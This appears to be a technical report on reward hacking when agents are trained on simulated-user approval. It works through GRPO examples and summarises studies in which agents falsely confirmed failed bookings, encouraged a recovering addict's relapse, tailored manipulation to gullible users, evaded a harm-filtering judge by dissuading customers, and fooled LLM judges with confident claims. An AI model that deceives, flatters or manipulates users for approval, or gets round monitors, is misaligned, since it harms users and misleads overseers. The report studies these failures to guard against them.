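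Suppose the tool fails in all four rollouts of a GRPO group. Three report the failure and score 0.2, and one claims success and scores 0.9. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.303, so the false claim gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each honest report about −0.58. A more forgiving simulated user that gave honest reports 0.8 instead of 0.2 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, which skips that division, would then give the false claim a smaller advantage, but still a positive one.

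The agent can learn to make false claims even if it rarely makes them at the start. If the untrained agent makes a false claim after 2% of failed bookings, a group of four failed bookings contains at least one about 8% of the time, a group of eight about 15%, and a group of 32 nearly half the time. Once most reports are false, the remaining honest ones are penalized. In a group with three false claims and one honest report, the honest one gets −1.73. A group of four false claims has no spread in reward, so it does not correct the agent.

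Training can discourage honest reports even before the agent has made a false claim. If three bookings in a group succeed and one fails, an honest report of the failure gets an advantage of −1.73 because the other three customers are happier. The agent had bad luck with the tool, but the update still lowers the probability of the words it used to admit the failure.

### How far training reward can drift from real performance

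Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, a different group from the one behind RLVER, prove a limit on how misleading a simulated user can be. For an agent $\pi$ in conversations of $H$ turns,

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

The left side is the difference between the agent's average total reward with real users and with simulated ones. $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward possible in a single turn. $\delta_i$ measures how differently the two kinds of user respond at turn $i$ when the conversation so far is the same. It is the sum, over all possible responses, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities of that response, averaged over the agent's conversations with real users. It is 0 if the users respond identically and 2 if their responses never overlap.

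The factor $H-i$ appears because an early error affects every later turn. For example, a simulated user that accepts a bad answer at turn 2 takes the conversation in a direction a real user would not have. In the proof, the mismatch between real and simulated histories grows at each turn by at most that turn's $\delta$, and the mismatch at each turn can reduce the reward at that turn. With seven turns and $\delta = 0.05$ at every turn, the bound is $28 \times 0.05 = 1.4$ times $R_{\max}$.

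Wang, Yuan and colleagues emphasise that the bound grows with the square of the conversation's length if errors are equal across turns. But this growth requires a reward at every turn. Many of the designs described so far give one reward at the end, so they need only the last turn's part of the proof. The bound is then $R_{\max}$ times the plain sum of the $\delta_i$, or 0.35 in the example.

#### Adding a scorer that can be wrong

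The theorem assumes that one correct reward function scores both the real and the simulated conversations. It therefore covers errors in what the simulated user says, but not in the scores it gives. The following extension is this report's own.

Let $q_t$ be the task quality achieved at turn $t$ and $a_t$ the approval given for it. The developer watches average approval in simulation, $J^{a}_{\text{sim}}$, but cares about average quality with real users, $J^{q}_{\text{real}}$. Adding and subtracting the quality achieved in simulation splits the difference in two:

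$$J^{a}_{\text{sim}}-J^{q}_{\text{real}} = \big(J^{a}_{\text{sim}}-J^{q}_{\text{sim}}\big)+\big(J^{q}_{\text{sim}}-J^{q}_{\text{real}}\big).$$

The theorem limits the second bracket, provided $q_t$ stays within $R_{\max}$. The first is the scorer's error, so

$$\big|J^{a}_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J^{q}_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i \;+\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\text{sim}}\big|a_t-q_t\big|.$$

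The added term is the expected difference between approval and task quality, summed over the turns of the trained agent's own conversations. In the booking example, let quality be the approval that the customer would give if it knew the outcome. Suppose also that the simulated customer writes exactly what a real one would, even when it can't see the tool fail, so every $\delta_i$ is zero. If the agent claims success after every failure, the added term is $0.3 \times (0.9-0.2) = 0.21$, which accounts for the entire rise from 0.69 to 0.90. This error remains even when the simulation is perfect, because the agent could fool a real customer too.

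The error can be tiny before training. If the untrained agent makes a false claim in 2% of failed bookings, the added term is $0.3 \times 0.02 \times 0.7 = 0.0042$. A developer who checked the scorer on the untrained agent's conversations would find it wrong in six out of a thousand, and might reasonably call it reliable. By the end of training the term has grown fiftyfold, although the scorer hasn't changed. The average now covers different conversations, because training favors those that get high approval, including approval given in error. The $\delta_i$ have the same weakness, since they are also averages over one particular agent's conversations.

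#### Scorers who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a very similar quantity for human evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. They define overestimation error as how much better a piece of work looks than it is, and underestimation error as how much worse it looks than it is. They average both over the system's own behaviour, so average apparent performance minus average true performance equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error.

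A theorem covers the case where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If one agent's work looks as good as possible to the evaluator but isn't the best possible, and another agent's work is the best possible but doesn't look it, the first agent must show at least one of two faults relative to the second. One is deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate its work more. The other is overjustification, where the agent makes the evaluator underestimate its work less, at the expense of the work itself.

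Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and sends error messages where the user never sees them. If the user tends not to suspect a hidden failure when the log is empty, feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. For overjustification, they describe an assistant that fills the log with detail the user doesn't want, because a sceptical user takes silence for inactivity. The equivalent at the airline would be an agent that reads back the full booking record after every step and runs out of turns. Pursuing approval can therefore harm the work even when everything the agent says is true.

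Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out the case where the AI system itself reports the outcome to the evaluator. That is the normal case when the evaluator is a simulated customer who cannot see the tools.

### What coupling adds

The extended bound has separate terms for the user's wrong reactions and the scorer's wrong scores, but in a coupled reward a single misreading can cause both.

Suppose the agent writes that the Thursday flight is confirmed when it isn't, and the simulated user accepts this as true. Playing the customer, the simulated user says thank you and outputs the stop signal, whereas some real customers would have asked why no confirmation email had arrived. It then scores the conversation 0.9. Because the simulated user accepted the false claim, it gave the wrong score and also never asked the question that could have exposed the claim.

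The same false claim could fool a separate judge, and a conversation that ended too soon leaves the judge less evidence. But the judge might catch a false claim that the simulated user accepted, especially if it has the tool records. Under a coupled reward, a false claim that convinces the user also earns a high score, so training pushes the agent towards conversations that both end too soon and score too highly.

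### Simulators that lose track of their goals

Approval can also be wrong because the simulated user strays from its goal. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, checked whether simulated users kept to each part of their goals on MultiWOZ and τ-bench. Models with up to 72 billion parameters had failure rates of 10% to 40%. The researchers also read about fifty conversations in which two smaller models played the users, and sorted the failures into five kinds. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each kind of failure if approval is the reward.

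| Failure | Share of failures | Example | Likely effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | The goal is to return one item and exchange another, but the user asks to return both | The agent earns approval for the wrong job |
| Contradiction | 23% | The user invents credit card details that its goal says it doesn't have | The agent gets past a step that should have stopped it |
| Wrongful termination | 21% | The user leaves before the agent has answered, or never leaves | Unfinished work can pass, and finished work can fail |
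| Poor length management | 12% | The turns run out before the user has asked for all its flights | A capable agent fails |
| Misprioritisation | 11% | The user leaves after one part of the goal, or keeps pressing for something impossible | Part of the job can count as the whole |

If such errors occur at random, regardless of what the agent writes, they mostly add noise and slow learning. They become more serious when the agent's wording affects how often they happen. Suppose the customer has two requests, the agent handles the second one correctly 60% of the time, and the simulated user fails to make it in 20% of conversations. If the user approves whenever the requests it has made are handled correctly, approval averages $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. Now suppose that some rollouts close the first request with a summary that sounds final, which raises the omission rate to 50%. Approval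 rises to 0.80, so GRPO will favour the summary, even though the share of conversations in which the agent completes both requests falls from 48% to 30%.

Mehri and colleagues reduce these failures by breaking the goal into parts and having a language model update the status of each part after every turn. Showing the simulated user this list before it writes improved the average success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points. Training the simulator on conversations produced this way raised the improvement to 11.0 points, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to as much as 14.1. The list records whether the user kept to its goal, not whether the agent achieved it. The model that updates the list reads the conversation, so it might also mark a booking as complete because the agent said so.

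### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent that maximises reward has a reason to interfere with the process that produces the reward. Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns information into a number, for example by editing the scoring program. Input tampering corrupts the information that the rule receives. In one grid-world example, an agent earns points for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to its own view. An agent can also game a reward without tampering with the rule or its inputs, by reaching a situation that a badly designed rule scores too highly.

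A false report of a booking is input tampering, since the simulated user has no other information about the booking. Steering the customer to easy topics and ending early are closer to gaming. Flattery is harder to classify. The scoring model's weights are frozen, so its rule for scoring a whole transcript never changes, and the rule simply overvalues flattery. But with a running emotion score like RLVER's, an early compliment can change the emotional state that the model uses to score later replies, which looks more like changing the rule partway through. Everitt and colleagues accept that the classification depends on which part of the set-up the designer treats as the reward function.

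Their test for a motive is more useful than the labels. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. In a causal diagram, the event must therefore lie on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no motive to tamper, however capable it becomes. A path makes a motive possible but not certain, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another. KB-InfoBot had no path from its wording to its reward, but a coupled reward from a language model has one, through the simulated user's beliefs or mood.

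Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs the information itself. The airline agent doesn't share its observations. It reads the tool's error message directly, so it loses no information by misinforming the customer.

One of their remedies is for the agent to judge its future plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. GRPO does not plan this way. The remedy also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the outside world. A simulated user violates that assumption, because the belief or mood that sets the score also determines what the user writes next. An agent could therefore have a reason to change the user's mood even if its score were protected, for example because a happier customer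 gives more hints.

### Influenceable rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider evaluators whose standards change. They add a variable $\theta$ for the evaluator's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the agent's actions affect it. The same action can then receive different rewards depending on the state from which the evaluator judges it. Two of the scoring rules they compare are

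$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $a_t$ is now the agent's action. With real-time reward, the evaluator judges each step as it happens, much like a simulated user that rates every turn. With final reward, the evaluator in its last state judges all the steps, much like a simulated user that gives one rating at the end.

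Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them after being exposed to them. Under real-time reward, Bob's first exposure earns −100 and each later one +100, so converting him increases the total reward if there are more than two steps. Under final reward, converting him increases the total even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob judges every step. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. Similarly, when a user rates a conversation at the end, the agent has had the whole conversation to influence that user.

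Keeping training conversations short gives an agent less time to change the user's standards and benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of standards, that influence becomes the best strategy over a long enough horizon if the average reward after the change is higher than the best the agent could earn without it. But a short horizon can also hide harms that appear later, as with clickbait, which attracts a click today and loses the reader's trust over the following weeks. A limit of eight or ten turns probably makes it harder to change a simulated customer's standards, but it also leaves the customer little time to discover that a booking doesn't exist.

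Much of Carroll and colleagues' paper is about which of a person's standards should count if they change, a question with no agreed answer for real people. The question is often easier for a simulated customer, because the developer wrote the hidden goal before the conversation began and can treat it as the standard throughout. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, as when a therapy chatbot goes on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought. This risk hardly matters when a simulated customer wants to change a flight, but it matters more for RLVER's characters who want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

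### Whether a better simulated user would be enough

A defender of coupled rewards can argue that these problems come from bad simulated users. If the simulated user understands its goal, knows what happened and isn't swayed by compliments, its approval will match task quality, leaving the agent little to exploit. This argument has some support. The model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved appropriately with simulated users whose feedback it could not game. Wang, Yuan and colleagues give their simulated user the correct answer so it can reject wrong ones.

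But this reply depends on the simulated user being good at catching lies. In the booking example, suppose the user scores each false claim it catches at 0. Lying still earns more on average than the 0.2 for honesty unless the user catches more than 78% of the lies. A more capable model may not reach that level, since *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* finds that models with greater general capability aren't necessarily more faithful simulated users.

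Accounting for the agent's habits would not be enough either. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true performance would be equal on average if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, conditions they call unrealistic. The agent always claims success and 30% of its claims are false, so a simulated user that met these conditions would give every claim 0.69, and the average would no longer be inflated. But an honest report of a failed booking would still get 0.2, so within a group of failed bookings, GRPO would keep reinforcing the false claims.

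The simulated user therefore has to know the outcome of each booking, which conflicts with its job of imitating a real customer, who cannot read the airline's tool records. A simulated user that can read them may object to an error no real customer could have noticed, or give the agent information it should have had to find. Wang, Yuan and colleagues report that simulators they prompted but did not train tended to reveal the correct answer too early. A developer can avoid the conflict by giving the records only to a second model call that does the scoring, as Qian and colleagues did with the list of missing details in IntentionGym. This makes the design less coupled, because the model that writes the customer's messages no longer decides the reward on its own.

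## What training on simulated approval did to models

Williams and colleagues released the founding experiment on this question in November 2024 and revised the paper for a conference in 2025. The agent mentioned earlier, which reported bookings it had never made, came from this experiment. The models are now old, but the paper tracks the harmful behaviors from their first appearance and describes two attempts to remove them.

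### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. Williams and colleagues wanted to imitate a company that trains on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down, so they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Many other preference-training methods need two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better, but a user who clicks a thumb has usually seen only one answer.

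For an answer $y$ in a conversation $x$, KTO computes

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is positive if the agent is now more likely to write that answer than a frozen reference copy of the model. Training then tries to raise

$$\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big)\ \text{for a good answer},\qquad \sigma\big(\beta(z-r)\big)\ \text{for a bad one}.$$

Here $z$ is a baseline that measures how far the agent has moved from the reference copy on average, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting $\beta$, which was 0.1 in this experiment, controls how soon the curve flattens. Once a good answer has become much more likely than the baseline, training does little to make it even more likely.

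In each round of training, the agent held one conversation from each of 160 starting points per environment. A language model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations became good examples and the bottom sixteenth became bad ones, or ten of each per 160 conversations. After one pass of KTO on these examples, the updated agent began the next round, and training continued until the average rating stopped rising. The researchers converted ratings into thumbs up or down because the models playing the user were very bad at following instructions to give a thumb only occasionally.

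Unlike GRPO, this method ranks conversations with different users against one another, so a reply can become a bad example because that user was hard to please. The choice of algorithm probably doesn't explain the results, though. In preliminary runs, the researchers trained only on the best conversations, without any bad examples, and similar behaviour emerged more slowly and less reliably.

### The four settings and who played the user

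Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 starting points across 28 sub-environments, such as gambling, theft and hotel reservations, and other models continued from them.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Starting points | User turns | Model that rated the agent | Model that wrote later user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: a user describes a harmful temptation | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None |
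| Booking-assistance: a booking tool fails out of the user's sight | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Action-advice: a user is unsure whether to do something risky | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Political-questions: a user asks for the agent's opinion | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None |

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for the ratings in action-advice because they found Llama-3-8B-Instruct too unrealistic for that setting. By a strict definition, only booking-assistance has a coupled reward, because the same model wrote the customer's later messages and rated the agent. But in all four settings, the rating model had to judge each reply as the user would, so the reward was simulated approval.

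Action-advice had an extra step. After the agent's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the program used that probability to decide at random whether the user did. Users who took the risk had a good experience, which tended to raise the ratings that followed, so the agent could get more reward by making the user more likely to take the risk.

### What the agents learned

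Before training, the agent showed almost no problematic behaviour, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the conversations for harm, lying and similar faults. In action-advice, they counted the users who went ahead with the action.

In the booking-assistance task, the original model told a customer who wanted a film festival pass that it had run into a technical problem and would try again. After training, it said it had found the information, invented a $50 weekend pass and offered to book it. It ended other conversations by falsely confirming a booking, including one for an anniversary dinner at a restaurant whose reservation system was down.

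Therapy-talk produced the most alarming replies. A chef who had stayed off heroin since an overdose asked whether a small dose would help him through a critic's visit, and the agent called it a great idea. When a pharmacist wanted to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the agent gave advice on how to keep colleagues from noticing.

In action-advice, the agent's advice became one-sided. It left out the drawbacks of the risky choice and told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of medication would probably make little difference. In political-questions, agreement with the user started high and rose until the agent endorsed even the most extreme views.

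The habits also appeared in situations where they had not been rewarded. An agent trained only in the action-advice environment consistently lied about bookings when the researchers placed it in the booking-assistance environment. The researchers also repeated the main experiment with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too.

### Singling out one user in fifty

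Every user in these runs was gameable, meaning that the agent could get a good rating from them by harmful means. That is implausible for people seeking therapy, many of whom would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in therapy-talk. The agent received notes describing gameable users as having traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and the rating model received the information that these users wanted encouragement to do what they were considering. The other users had independent characters and wanted the agent to talk them out of it.

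Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. In two test conversations, a man asked for help with his temper in the same words, but he was described in the notes as independent in one and gullible in the other. The agent praised the independent man's courage and offered to explore the causes of his temper. It told the gullible man that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

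A rare kind of user can have a large influence because the training examples come from the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. If 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while everyone else does the reverse, then giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 8.88. Tailoring the reply to each kind of user earns 9, a gain that would hardly show on a chart of average reward. But among 1,600 conversations, 32 are with gameable users and 100 become bad examples. If all the conversations compete in one ranking, as in the published algorithm, sound advice to gameable users could account for 32 of those 100. The agent would then get many examples that mark good advice as bad, nearly all of them with notes describing a gullible person.

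The researchers also tested whether the agent needed such an obvious label, using populations in which half the users were gameable.

- When the only difference was a favourite colour, the agent learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue. It did so faster than with the gullibility label, possibly because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful.
- When subtle differences in the opening message were the only clue, the agent struggled with one turn but managed easily with two.
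- When the starting points were identical and the agent had to work out the difference from the conversation, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with other users.

None of these tests combined a rare kind of user with a subtle clue, which would be much harder for the agent. With the ratings above, encouragement earns more reward on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of users are gameable, the slightest hint is enough. If only 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a hint has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A note about dependence on the chatbot might be that informative, but a turn of phrase probably isn't. In the 2025 revision, Williams and colleagues say that whether tailoring benefits the agent depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

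### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers ran the trained agents on three public tests. The first measures how far the model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem or an argument becomes warmer when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third, RealToxicityPrompts, counts toxic completions when the model finishes sentences. Lower scores are better on all three.

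| Agent | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests detected some of the problems. Two of the three scores got worse for the therapy-talk agent whose users were all gameable, and for the political-questions agent. But the booking agent scored the same as the untrained model, and the action-advice agent scored better than before training. The agent that targeted 2% of users also passed, because nothing in the quiz questions resembled a note about a dependent patient. The test prompts also contained no failed tool calls for the booking agent to lie about.

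Reading the agent's reasoning was a poor safeguard. The researchers gave a therapy-talk agent a private scratchpad to fill in before each reply, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, the scratchpad contained a note that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, yet the agent advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these justifications are weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. They do show that a reader who trusted the scratchpad could be reassured about harmful advice.

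### Adding safety data

As one remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. They took the examples from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had compared pairs of answers. They labelled the preferred answer in each pair good and the other bad, so that KTO could use them. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

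The scores on the public tests improved much more. The therapy-talk agent trained with HH-RLHF data scored 0.06 and 0.24 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity, all better than the original model, but it still encouraged users' harmful wishes. The added examples had trained it to do well on prompts like those in the tests, while simulated approval still rewarded it for encouraging those wishes. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that adding the data had solved the problem.

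### Using a judge to filter the training conversations

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the agent could learn from them. The simulated user still supplied the reward. The researchers tried judging harm with a general question, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. Another version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the strict scale and the negative examples didn't add together when the two were combined.

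In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, yet the agent still learned to produce them, even though it trained only on borderline conversations that the judge let through. This probably happened because the mildly encouraging conversations earned higher ratings than the firm ones, and the agent took that pattern further than any of its examples did. If so, the judge could be more useful after training, as a filter on the agent's replies to users, since the conversations it passed were much less harmful than average.

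In booking-assistance, the judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The judge stopped the agent from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the agent learned to talk customers out of booking instead. It told the film fan that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer before paying for a whole weekend. The agent never told the customer about the error, and its reply contained no false statement for the judge to catch.

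GPT-4o-mini was also used to measure how often this happened. When its prompt asked about harm and deception in general, it let many of these replies into the training data. When the prompt asked specifically whether the agent was trying to dissuade the customer from booking, it could detect them. So the failure was at least partly due to the prompt rather than the judge's ability. But a developer would only think to write the specific prompt if they already knew about this tactic.

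In his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, given shortly before the paper came out, Carroll compared blocking manipulation to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each form is blocked. A listener asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that the developer could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the agent seemed to distinguish the traits that mattered. Leaving those users out might help in therapy-talk, but in booking-assistance every user is gameable, because none can see the tool.

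### Users who were gameable by design

A sceptic can say that Williams and colleagues built the weakness they found into their simulations. In the overspending version of therapy-talk, they told the rating model that the gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In booking-assistance, they told the rating model that the user doesn't like errors, made the tool fail every time, and informed the agent in its prompt that users would not know about an error unless it told them. They concede that the constant failures, and the good outcomes of risky choices in action-advice, are somewhat unrealistic.

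Their main reply is that a small minority of gameable users is enough. They expect such a minority among real people because some users like to hear that they are right, some rate a reply before its consequences appear, and others may reward harmful replies on purpose.

This is a good answer for therapy-talk, provided the agent can tell who belongs to the minority. It doesn't help much with action-advice, where the harmful choice earns reward only if it goes well for the user. It isn't needed for booking-assistance, because every customer there can be deceived, and the agent still has an incentive to lie when the tool fails only sometimes, as in the earlier example with a 30% failure rate.

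The settings also differ in whether approval matched what the user wanted. In therapy-talk, the gameable user's hidden goal was to get encouragement, and approval rose as the agent served that goal better. The harm came from the goal itself, so an accurate simulated user would not have prevented it. The booking agent is the clearer example of an agent gaining approval without doing the task well, since the customer wanted a table and didn't get one.

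Simulated users also differ from people more generally. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found positive feedback in 99.62% of conversations with simulated users and 25.05% of those with people, who mostly gave no feedback at all. Simulated users promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.58% of conversations, and people did so in 13.61%. With differences this large, it is unsafe to estimate from simulations how often a deployed chatbot would learn to manipulate real customers. The differences are less reassuring for anyone who trains an agent on simulated approval, because the overly generous simulated user then supplies the reward.

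### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after the experiment, a milder case occurred in a product with real users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

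The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and likely amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

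OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the sycophancy. The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release was specifically for sycophancy. The trial with a small group of users also went well, but one measure in such trials is the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward used, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it.

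The case supports the general point that training on approval can make a model more agreeable without ordinary tests detecting it. It is weaker evidence for the more extreme findings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one signal among several, the update also changed other things, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't mention lies about failed tools or the targeting of vulnerable users. It does say that the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The therapy-talk agent also used memory to recognise most of its targets.

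### Newer models and longer conversations

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the Gemma-2 models are far weaker than current systems, and the main experiments had at most two user turns. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm was not significantly higher than in short conversations. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible but not supported by their long runs.

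RLVER comes closer to current practice, though it was not designed as a replication. Its agent was newer and its conversations were longer, yet *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* measured only a small rise in endorsement. The users may explain the difference, since RLVER's characters wanted comfort or advice and few wanted approval for something dangerous. The tests also differed, so the comparison can't show that newer models are less affected by the pressure.

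Tests for manipulation have also become more direct. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes what people believe and do, and some of the decisions have real stakes. Williams and colleagues could measure the tactics, but had to rely on a language model's ratings to judge whether they worked. Running the newer tests on an agent before and after training on simulated approval would show whether what it learned also works on people.

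## Giving the scoring to a separate judge

A developer who distrusts the simulated user's opinion can keep it as the customer and have a second language model give the score. The main advantage is that the developer can show this judge anything, including the tool records, without making the simulated customer less realistic. But when the judge supplies the reward, its mistakes affect every update. Williams and colleagues used a judge only to filter conversations, and their booking agent still found a tactic that the judge's instructions didn't cover.

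### What the judge reads

A judge that reads only the transcript may be less able to score the conversation than the simulated user. It gets the same claim that the Thursday flight is confirmed, with no more evidence to check it against, and it isn't given the customer's limit of 100 dollars. Each row of the table adds one kind of information to everything in the rows above it.

| What the judge receives | What it can now catch | What can still earn a high score |
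|---|---|---|
| The transcript | Rudeness, contradictions, a request the agent ignored | A false report that the booking succeeded |
| The hidden goal | The wrong date, a price over the limit, a request the customer never got to make | The same false report |
| Tool calls and results | A booking that the agent reported but never made | Talking the customer out of booking |
| A checklist for the task | Any fault the developer listed, including dissuasion | Faults nobody listed, and padding that ticks off items |

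Knowing the hidden goal also lets the judge catch an agent that steered the customer to an easier topic or closed the conversation early. Flattery and confident wording can raise the score in every row of the table.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives its judge much less to read. The study checks whether agents that review a set of files claim to have read more than they did. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the agent's final message, its saved report, and a measured list of the files whose contents the agent saw, but not the transcript or the raw tool output. It decides only whether the agent's account matches the list. In the airline example, the judge would check the agent's last message against a record of what changed in the booking database, so an honest report of a failed booking would pass.

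Another option is to give the judge tools to inspect the results directly. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune: Confirmation Bias in Agent-as-a-judge* (2026), a judge read the record of a text-editing task and ran seven checks on the finished files before giving its verdict. Such a judge can still show confirmation bias by looking for evidence that supports its initial assumption.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a safeguard that needs fewer resources. The ZeroGUI system queries its judge several times and counts a task as done only if all the answers agree. If a judge accepts a false claim 30% of the time and its errors are independent, three queries will all accept it only 2.7% of the time. But the errors are hardly independent when the same model reads the same persuasive sentence three times. Requiring unanimity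 also rejects more real successes. A judge that recognises 90% of them on one reading would pass only 73% on three independent readings.

### Judges that saw the tool results and still believed the agent

Even a judge that sees the tool results often misses a false report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where code checks the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures the agent claimed success in its last message.

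Five language models then judged a sample of these conversations. Advani measured how well the judges' scores separated false successes from real ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge reached 0.576 when given the whole conversation, including the tool results. Deleting the agent's last message raised the best result to 0.640. Deleting everything the agent wrote gave 0.605, and adding the benchmark's description of the task gave 0.632.

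Comparing false claims with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, matters more for training. The agent failed in both cases, so a good judge would score them about equally. But the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judge gave the false claim the better score in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. With such a judge, GRPO would reinforce false claims over honest reports, as it would with the simulated customer's ratings.

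Advani attributes this to the judges treating confident language as evidence that the work was done. Rewriting honest failures in a confident style changed the verdict in about 20% to 25% of cases. A current judge might do better, since all five judges date from 2024 or 2025. A database check can also fail because of one wrong detail in an otherwise complete job, which is harder to notice than a booking that never happened. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a judge uses the records it receives.

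False claims by the agents made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the agent's work by inspecting the state of the system. Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference, because telecom is the only domain that allows it.

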